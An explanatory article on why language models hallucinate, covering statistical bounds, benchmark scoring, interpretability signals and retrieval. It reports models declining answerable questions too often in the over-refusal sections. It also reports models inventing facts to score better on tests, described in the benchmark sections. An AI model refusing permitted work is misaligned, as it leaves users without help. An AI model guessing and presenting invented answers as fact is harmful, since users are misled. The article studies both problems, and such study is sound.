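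The supplement by Kalai and colleagues proves the main result by considering questions that the training text never answers. Nothing in the trained model depends on the answer to such a question, so the proof can treat the correct answer as if it were drawn at random after training. If the classifier accepts a share a of the possible answers, it will reject the correct one with probability 1 − a and accept a random wrong one with probability a. Averaged over the two halves of the test, its chance of a mistake is 1/2, whatever a is. The factor of two in Theorem 1 cancels this 1/2, so the model's error rate should be about as large as the share of questions that call for an answer the training text never gave.

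Nobody can count that share directly, but it can be estimated from the number of things that occur exactly once in a sample. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings and 50 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. This is because, if the birdwatcher took each sighting in turn and looked for its species among the other 999, it would be missing in exactly 50 cases.

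The equivalent for training text is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once divided by N. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 is the number of valid responses (the correct answer and "I don't know"). The term with N allows for chance variation in a finite sample.

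Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 0.2. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the finite-sample term is (35 + 110.5) ÷ 10,000, or 0.0146. The model should state a false birthday in at least 18.0% of its responses, less δ. For the same singleton rate, the sample size makes a large difference:

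| Statements in the training text | Finite-sample term | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.903 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The usual summary of the theorem, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, is an approximation for very large samples and well-calibrated models.

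The bound is also close to the best possible. In the example with 100 million statements, a perfectly calibrated model described by Kalai and colleagues would have an error rate of at most 20.1%. The model memorizes every birthday in the training text, including those that appear only once, and guesses at random about everyone else, so it makes errors only about people whose birthdays it never saw. The singletons only help to estimate how often such people will come up.

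This model also shows why adding admissions of ignorance to the training text is not enough. For each person, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer occurs in the text distribution. If the person's birthday was not in its training text, it guesses the rest of the time.

The theorem concerns only false statements. Error-free training text would make a model more accurate, but the answers it gives from its weights would still be ungrounded, even when they are correct.

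Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text, a single way of writing each fact and the same mix of questions in training and use, and they expect more errors where these assumptions fail. They also assume that facts are independent, but errors may be fewer where one fact gives a clue to another, as a surname can to a birthplace. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the predicted relationship on small bodies of text and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared once. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, calibration became worse and hallucination fell by half in some cases. Both results fit the theory, although they don't show how closely a commercial model would follow it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*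 (2026) builds on an earlier version of the bound.

### Invented references and miscounted letters

The singleton rate does not explain every hallucination. Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound gives no information. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Published works should also have a low singleton rate, because authors list them on web pages and CVs and other people cite them, yet models have often invented references.

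The preprint version of the *Nature* paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports three models' answers to a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None of the models searched the web. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave another and placed it at MIT in 2007. The actual title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and Kalai completed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

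Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning that the network is badly suited to storing or computing the answer even if the training text contains what it needs. A database of titles compiled from the same text would be more reliable. They express this with a quantity called opt, the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve:

err ≥ 2 × opt − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

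For example, the trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model cannot tell the sentences apart and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

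Counting letters is a modern example. DEEPSEEK contains one D, but when asked to count the Ds, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 6 and 7. These models process text as tokens, typically dividing the word into D/EEP/SEE/K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, their answers differed because of the models rather than the data.

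The explanation is convincing for letters, where there is an identifiable obstacle and a way around it, but it is much less specific for references. Nobody can calculate opt for a large modern network, so the theory does not predict how often a model will invent a title. One possible cause is misleading associations between words, which Kang and Choi found in GPT-J. Kalai and Vempala (2023) suggest limited capacity as another in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

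### Does this make hallucination inevitable?

Many readers took the work of Kalai and colleagues to mean that language models will always hallucinate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported it that way, and a university library guide, Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, cites the preprint in a passage that calls hallucinations inevitable. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says the opposite, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this reading, but the mathematics supports it.

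The simplest counterexample is a program that answers "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful one, which combines a calculator with a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and abstains on everything else. Neither program is calibrated, so neither contradicts Theorem 1. In the single-birthday example, if "I don't know" counts as a valid text and the training text always states the date, a model that always abstains gives a probability of 1 to a text that never occurs in the training distribution. So δ is 1, the right-hand side of the inequality falls below zero, and an error rate of zero is possible.

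Theorem 1 also holds for a finished chatbot, but δ is small only as long as training aims to predict text. Post-training has other aims and can teach a model to move probability from 365 guesses to an admission of ignorance. This makes the model more honest but worse at predicting text, and the bound then no longer forces any particular error rate. A chatbot that still guesses does so for other reasons, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers score their models.

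Search removes a different part of the argument. The proof of Theorem 3 assumes that the correct answer is unrelated to anything available to the model. If software puts a page with Lora Johnston's birthday into the input, the model only has to copy the date, so the misclassification rate in Theorem 1 can be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, since a program that could detect such errors could also discard them. Search does not help if no page records the birthday, and it does not teach a model to count letters.

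### What the other impossibility proofs assume

Kalai and Vempala had proved the first version of the singleton bound, without prompts or abstentions, in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate". Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Such a sentence is plausible as text, but almost any that a model made up would be false. If half of all such facts in the training text appear only once, about half of those a calibrated model writes should be made up. The proof assumes that the training text is true, that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the text makes one unseen statement more believable than another. Despite the title, Kalai and Vempala warn that the result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and they expect post-training to reduce the problem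 while making models somewhat less calibrated.

Would it help, then, simply to give up calibration? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not sufficient. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If true statements are few and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model with any innovation at all will almost certainly give some probability to falsehoods. The bound on the amount is strong. Let K be the maximum number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

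hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (ε|U|))

For instance, if K is a thousandth of |U|, there is at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of the probability a model gives to new statements falls on false ones. The model could avoid this only by never writing new statements.

This argument assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for sandwiches and birthdays. It fails for sums, where a model that has learned arithmetic can tell a true unseen statement from a false one, and for mathematical proofs, whose steps a model can check. Das and Srivastava themselves point out that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even if the model continues to innovate. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) conclude that truthful training data alone cannot guarantee a model that does not hallucinate, even when there are only two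 hypotheses to choose between. They also find that learning becomes possible if the designer builds in assumptions that match the facts.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument, from the theory of computation. They treat a model as a program that turns each question into an answer, and they use a function f to represent the one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from f's. They list all the models under consideration, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then construct f so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. In a second version, the correct answer to sₙ differs from the answers of h₀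 through hₙ, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof covers any architecture and any amount of training data, but it relies on correct answers chosen to defeat the models. Real facts, such as birthdays and capital cities, are not chosen that way. The proof therefore rules out a program that could learn every conceivable set of correct answers, which is far more than a chatbot needs to do. Xu and colleagues also accept two important exceptions. A model that never answers cannot hallucinate, and their theorem about models in general does not apply to one that receives outside knowledge, for example from a database.

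Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply directly in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the theorem but deny that it explains failures in practice, because an infinite set of questions can still almost never come up. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, so frequent hallucinations are due to a model's data or its algorithm.

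They are right about the computability argument, but "enough" data is a demanding condition. Singletons, items that appear exactly once in the data, are a sign that the data do not cover all the questions people will ask, and collecting more text may not get rid of them. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections with a long tail of rare items, a constant fraction of items are singletons however large the collection grows.

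Abstention changes the computability argument as well. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions a program can answer if it may abstain but must never be wrong. In arithmetic with addition and multiplication, no program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on statements that are neither. For arithmetic with addition alone, such a program exists. These are worst-case results, and Imamura does not use them to estimate how often real models err. They also don't limit a program that answers from a finite list of recorded birthdays, since it can look up the people on the list and abstain on everyone else.

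## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Chatbots still guess after post-training, partly because of how developers score them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so saying "I don't know" scores no better than making up a date. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which wrong answers lose no marks. A student who guesses "September 10" as a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while one who leaves the question blank is certain to get no marks. Over thousands of questions, the student who guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable student who leaves blanks.

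### When a guess pays

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is always the best strategy when correct answers earn points and both wrong answers and abstentions score zero. If a question has a finite list of possible answers and at least one is correct, their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero. This holds even if the model has almost no evidence for its choice.

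Deductions for mistakes change the result. Let a correct answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0 and a wrong answer score −L. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

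For a model whose best answer is 60% likely to be correct, the penalty decides what it should do:

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Expected score of answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive as a penalty of L points, without negative marks, by giving L ÷ (1 + L) points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be correct, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3. Under either scheme, the model needs a fairly accurate estimate of p, its chance of being correct, because it will answer too often if it overestimates p.

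No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. In its published rules for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify by how much.

### What popular tests reward

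Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests from four public leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix problems in real software, admitting that it can't find a fix scores the same as submitting one that doesn't work. The tenth test, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details.

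Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration is useful to know, but it doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question incorrectly with a stated confidence of 0% has a perfect calibration score, but a user who ignores the confidence figure would get only false answers.

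How a benchmark scores wrong answers can change which model ranks first. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point, each error lost one, and abstentions scored zero, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

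Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests don't cause hallucinations directly. They argue that developers use test scores to choose training data, network designs and training methods, and so tend to keep whatever raises the scores. This is plausible, but the proof only establishes what the scoring rewards, and the paper doesn't measure how strongly companies respond to it. The incentive can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than an older model on this measure.

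### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a change in scoring would make a developer more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models and applied a consistency check. The model answers each question twice, independently, and is then given the question with both answers to judge whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

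The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. Each share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score with a penalty of 1, so it may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Score with a penalty of 1, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 |
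| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 |

The check removed about two thirds of Gemini's wrong answers, but also some correct ones, because a model that gives one right and one wrong answer now abstains. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it would improve all four scores if each error lost a point.

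The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. The rule gave the model 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four models abstained more often as this credit rose, and the check now improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

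The researchers used a different procedure at a penalty of 0. Since the question told the model always to make its best guess, the second step had it choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Gemini's accuracy rose from 71% to 73% because the model got a second try. The abstaining version of the check would still have lowered it.

Models scored higher when told the rule, even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. GPT-5-mini also responded to the opposite instruction. When told to guess, it answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and overtook o4-mini. But the models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models had negative scores without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

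The main limitation, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that real users seldom state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lift's capacity doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow instructions about risk, whereas everyday use requires it to recognize the risk from the question. The experiment also treated every response as correct, wrong or an abstention, with no separate category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1837".

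### Signals for known and unknown names

A model can use a confidence threshold to decide whether to answer only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a network, has found such signals.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, examined two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the activity in one layer of a network into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at once. For each pattern they calculated

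separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and, for unknown names, the same difference the other way round. A few patterns separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name. One became active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another became active for "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown. The best of these patterns appeared in the middle layers.

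To find out whether the patterns affect the answers, the researchers added them to the network's activity artificially:

new activity = old activity + α × pattern

where α sets the strength. When they added the "unknown" pattern, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the network could no longer produce this pattern, it declined far less often. Adding the "known" pattern led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, about whom it had previously declined to answer. These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The researchers also used values of α that made the added pattern about twice as strong as the layer's normal activity, so the experiment shows that the patterns can control abstention but says less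 about how much they do so in ordinary use.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact, later parts of the network normally carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. The "unknown" pattern weakens this transfer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, an active circuit makes the model reply that it has too little information. When the question contains a familiar name, a "known entity" signal switches this circuit off and the model answers. Claude answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about "Michael Batkin", a name it did not recognize. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, Claude said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

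Such mistakes also happen without interference. Claude may recognize a name without having any other information about the person, and that recognition can then switch off the default refusal even though the model has no answer. This may help explain why chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since a model could easily recognize a frequently cited researcher's name without having learned the title. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions.

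### Why the warning can come too late

A familiar name is only one reason a model might answer when it shouldn't. A question may have no known answer, or the user may have supplied a document that doesn't contain the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied such cases in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). They took 1,000 items from each of three collections: open questions, some with no definite answer; reading passages, some of which don't contain the answer; and questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing.

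The researchers compared two of the scores that a model gives to possible first words of its reply:

Δ = highest score of a word that begins an answer − highest score of a word that begins an abstention

The model is inclined to answer if Δ is zero or more, and to abstain if Δ is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Unanswerable questions generally had a lower Δ than answerable ones, so the models carried information about which questions they should decline. But Δ was still zero or higher for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen-3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma-3 4B.

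Next they looked for the parts of each network that controlled the choice. They gave each candidate part an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise Δ for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed all the gates open or all of them closed. The parts whose gates did not follow this second pressure mattered for the decision, and they made up about 5% of the parts in a typical model. Those that favour answering were generally in earlier layers, while many that favour abstention acted only in the last fifth of the network, where the push towards an answer was often already too strong to reverse.

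Strengthening the late signal only partly fixes this. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified it up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even when the researchers multiplied the signal by a thousand, the models answered some unanswerable questions.

A small additional network did better at deciding whether the model should answer, using the activity of the same parts. With it, the models wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%, and the overall share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4%. The models thus held more information about their limits than their first words showed. The gain shrank to 6.9 points on two collections that the network had not been trained on, which suggests that part of it depended on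 the type of question.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, since Claude declined by default while the open models first built up a tendency to answer. Differences between the models or between the questions could explain this. If all the names in an unanswerable question are familiar, a signal based on name recognition would give no warning. Nguyen and colleagues also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday for someone whose real one is on record.

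### Training that rewards "I don't know"

Ferrando and colleagues found their patterns in Gemma 2 before its post-training, and these patterns also controlled whether the finished chat model declined to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. If so, developers only have to teach a model to decline when the signal is weak, and can skip the hopeless task of teaching it which of millions of facts it knows.

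One way to teach a model to say it does not know is fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses. According to the Gemma 2 technical report, which Ferrando and colleagues cite, examples that encourage the model to decline to answer improved its factual accuracy scores. The developers of Llama 3.1 also describe fine-tuning for this purpose.

Fine-tuning on new facts could train a model to guess. Suppose a developer adds the example response "Lora Johnston was born on May 30, 1989", but the model never learned her birthday in pretraining. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the weights shift to make a date more likely after a question about an unfamiliar name. The model may eventually learn this birthday, but it also gets practice in answering when its internal signal indicates that it should decline. Examples with facts the model already knows would not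 do this harm. A careful developer would therefore first test what the model knows and write "I don't know" as the example response for everything else. This reasoning gives only the direction of the effect, and the size would depend on how many such examples there are and how long the training lasts.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing a random birthday scores 1/365 on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so training favours the guess. If "I don't know" scores 0.5 instead, training favours it whenever a guess would be right less than half the time. A model with a 60% chance of being right should then still answer, but it should abstain if "I don't know" scores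 0.75.

The model is never given its true chance of answering a particular question correctly. It learns from averages over questions that look alike to it, so it can become cautious about unfamiliar names in general but still answer wrongly when asked for the unfamiliar birthday of a familiar person. If the reward for saying "I don't know" is too high, the model can earn it by declining questions it could have answered.

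Neither approach has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite large tests in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably on questions about the future, questions with false premises and questions that leave out necessary information. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. A model that usually abstains when asked about unknown names may still state next year's election result as fact.

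### How often current models guess

Some tests now deduct points for errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched one such test, *AA-Omniscience*, in November 2025. It had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1 and declining to answer scored 0. All but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, and the best scored only slightly above zero.

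Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis released the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 on a scale from −100 to 100 and answers 79% of the questions correctly.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

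hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them. It can therefore be high for a model that is seldom wrong.

Fable 5.2, for example, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 79 − 67 = 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 100 − 79 = 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is about 12 ÷ 21 = 57%. Because the published 79 and 67 are rounded, each could be off by half a point, so the share of wrong answers is between about 11% and 13%, and the hallucination rate is between about 51% and 63%.

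Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%, so wrong answers make up no more than about 4% of its responses, whatever its accuracy. The tradeoff is that it gives fewer correct answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64. Gemini's net score is therefore at most 64, which means its accuracy is at most about 66% and it leaves at least a third of the questions without a fully correct answer.

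Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon answers 60% of the questions correctly. Its wrong answers would be 4% of the remaining 40%, or 1.6% of all questions. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score about 58 against Fable's 67. With a penalty of 3, it would score about 55, while Fable would drop to 79 − 36 = 43. Someone looking for ideas to check would probably prefer Fable, while someone who acts on answers without checking them would be safer with Gemini.

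The hallucination rate can rise when a model gets better. If Fable 5.2 answered only 60% of the questions correctly, with the same 12% of wrong answers, its rate would be 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. If it then learned the answers to another 19% of the questions, on which it had previously abstained, its rate would rise to 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, with no new errors. A program that always abstains has a rate of zero.

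This also explains how LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, can have the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to identify what it can't answer. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with some ability has to assess whether it can answer each question.

Early results from *AA-Omniscience* also showed that a model can know a lot and still guess when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models, but their hallucination rates were more than three times that of the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku. Artificial Analysis attributed the higher rates to their tendency to guess. However, none of these measures covers whether answers are tied to sources.

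### Withholding credit for invented material

Another test from Artificial Analysis, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, does check a model's work against the documents supplied with each task. Developed with the legal AI company Harvey, it has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three judges grades the work against a list of criteria. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

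This rule deters invention much more strongly than deducting one point per error. In a memo that already meets nine out of ten criteria, a made-up clause might satisfy the tenth, but it could also lose the model all the points it has earned. Details that no criterion requires can only lower the score. The rule is also close to how a client would judge the work, since a legal memo with one invented contract term may be worse than no memo. It relies on judges to notice the invention and decide whether it is material, and it applies only to tasks that come with documents to check against.

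### When models decline too often

A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily better. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the subject of the question correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on only about 3%. Abstaining clearly helped here, since Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. But Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions, GPT-5-Mini 49.7% and GPT-oss-20B 55.9%, and the paper warns that such frequent refusals severely limit a model's usefulness.

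Whether these refusals are excessive depends on how the model would have answered otherwise. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess on SimpleQA, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of the questions. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was correct, so GPT-5-mini had been right to decline most of these questions. The open models studied by Nguyen and colleagues are more concerning because they declined nearly a third of the questions that did have an answer.

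Users who keep getting "I don't know" may also switch to a model that answers everything, so a developer who wants to keep them has a reason to lower the threshold again. *KGHaluBench* proposes "constructive abstention", in which the model declines but explains how the user can find reliable information. Asked for Lora Johnston's birthday, it could suggest a public register of births. The user could then look up the date instead of trusting the model's answer, provided that the model doesn't invent the source.

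## How much does giving a model search or documents help?

Search helps most with short factual questions. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly without search. *HalluHard* cites 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. The two tests may have differed in other settings, but search probably accounts for most of the gap, because a question with one short answer often needs only one good page. There is little left to gain on SimpleQA, since about 3% of its reference answers are thought to be wrong. But on long answers about specialized subjects, the best model in *HalluHard* failed on about 30% of what the researchers checked, even with search.

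### From question to answer in five steps

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), connecting a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Most systems now form a query, retrieve candidate texts, rank them, place the best passages in the model's input and write the answer. Each step can fail. Suppose a user in Cardiff asks a chatbot, "Do I have to pay for my prescription?" Prescriptions are free in Wales, but many adults in England pay a charge for each item.

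The system first turns the message into a search query, such as "NHS prescription charge". If the user mentioned Cardiff several messages earlier, the query may leave it out, and every later step will then work on the wrong question.

Next, the software retrieves candidate texts. A keyword search looks for pages that contain the words of the query. A vector search looks for similar meaning instead. A neural network turns the query into a list of numbers q and each stored passage into a list d, and the software computes

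similarity = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Retrieval software gives high scores to passages on the same topic as the query. But a page about prescription charges in England and one about free prescriptions in Wales have nearly the same topic, so their scores may be almost equal. Retrieval also fails when the right page is missing from the index, is behind a paywall or is in a format that the software can't open.

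The system then ranks the candidates, often with a slower but more accurate model, and keeps only the top few. England has many more people than Wales, so pages about English rules tend to attract more readers and links. A ranking that rewards popularity will put those pages first.

After that, the software copies passages from the top pages into the model's input, usually in shortened form. The program that checks claims for *HalluHard* is a retrieval system that illustrates how much text such systems discard. Each search returns five candidates. The program typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF, picks the most relevant blocks of text and keeps about 1,500 words. A cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. Systems that read only a search engine's short previews lose even more, because the evidence may be in a table or footnote that the preview leaves out.

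Finally, the model writes the answer. It can overlook the Welsh page, merge it with the English one or add a detail that neither page contains.

Small failure rates add up over these steps. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole process succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Lewis and colleagues expressed the influence of retrieval on the answer in a formula:

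p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the highest-ranked passages. Suppose the system gives a weight of 0.7 to the English page and 0.3 to the Welsh one, and the model follows whichever page it is given 90% of the time and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The probability that it tells the user in Cardiff to pay is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The answer is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the model follows each page quite reliably, because the wrong page ranked higher. Today's chatbots usually put all the passages into one input without explicit weights, but they depend on the ranking in the same way.

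### When the page and the weights disagree

A model given a retrieved page still uses what it learned in training, because both the page and the weights affect the score of each possible next word.

Take a model trained before Pope Francis died in April 2025, with a newer page in its input that names Leo XIV as pope. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only two answers are possible and that, without the page, the model would give Francis a probability of 90% and Leo 10%. The odds are 9 to 1 for Francis. If the page raises Leo's score by an amount b, the formula that turns scores into probabilities divides these odds by exp b:

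| Rise in Leo's score | Odds for Francis | Probability of answering "Francis" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 14% |

When a page given to a model contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may still give the old answer. Whether it follows the page depends on how it was trained, how clearly the page is written and how strongly the model's weights favour the old answer.

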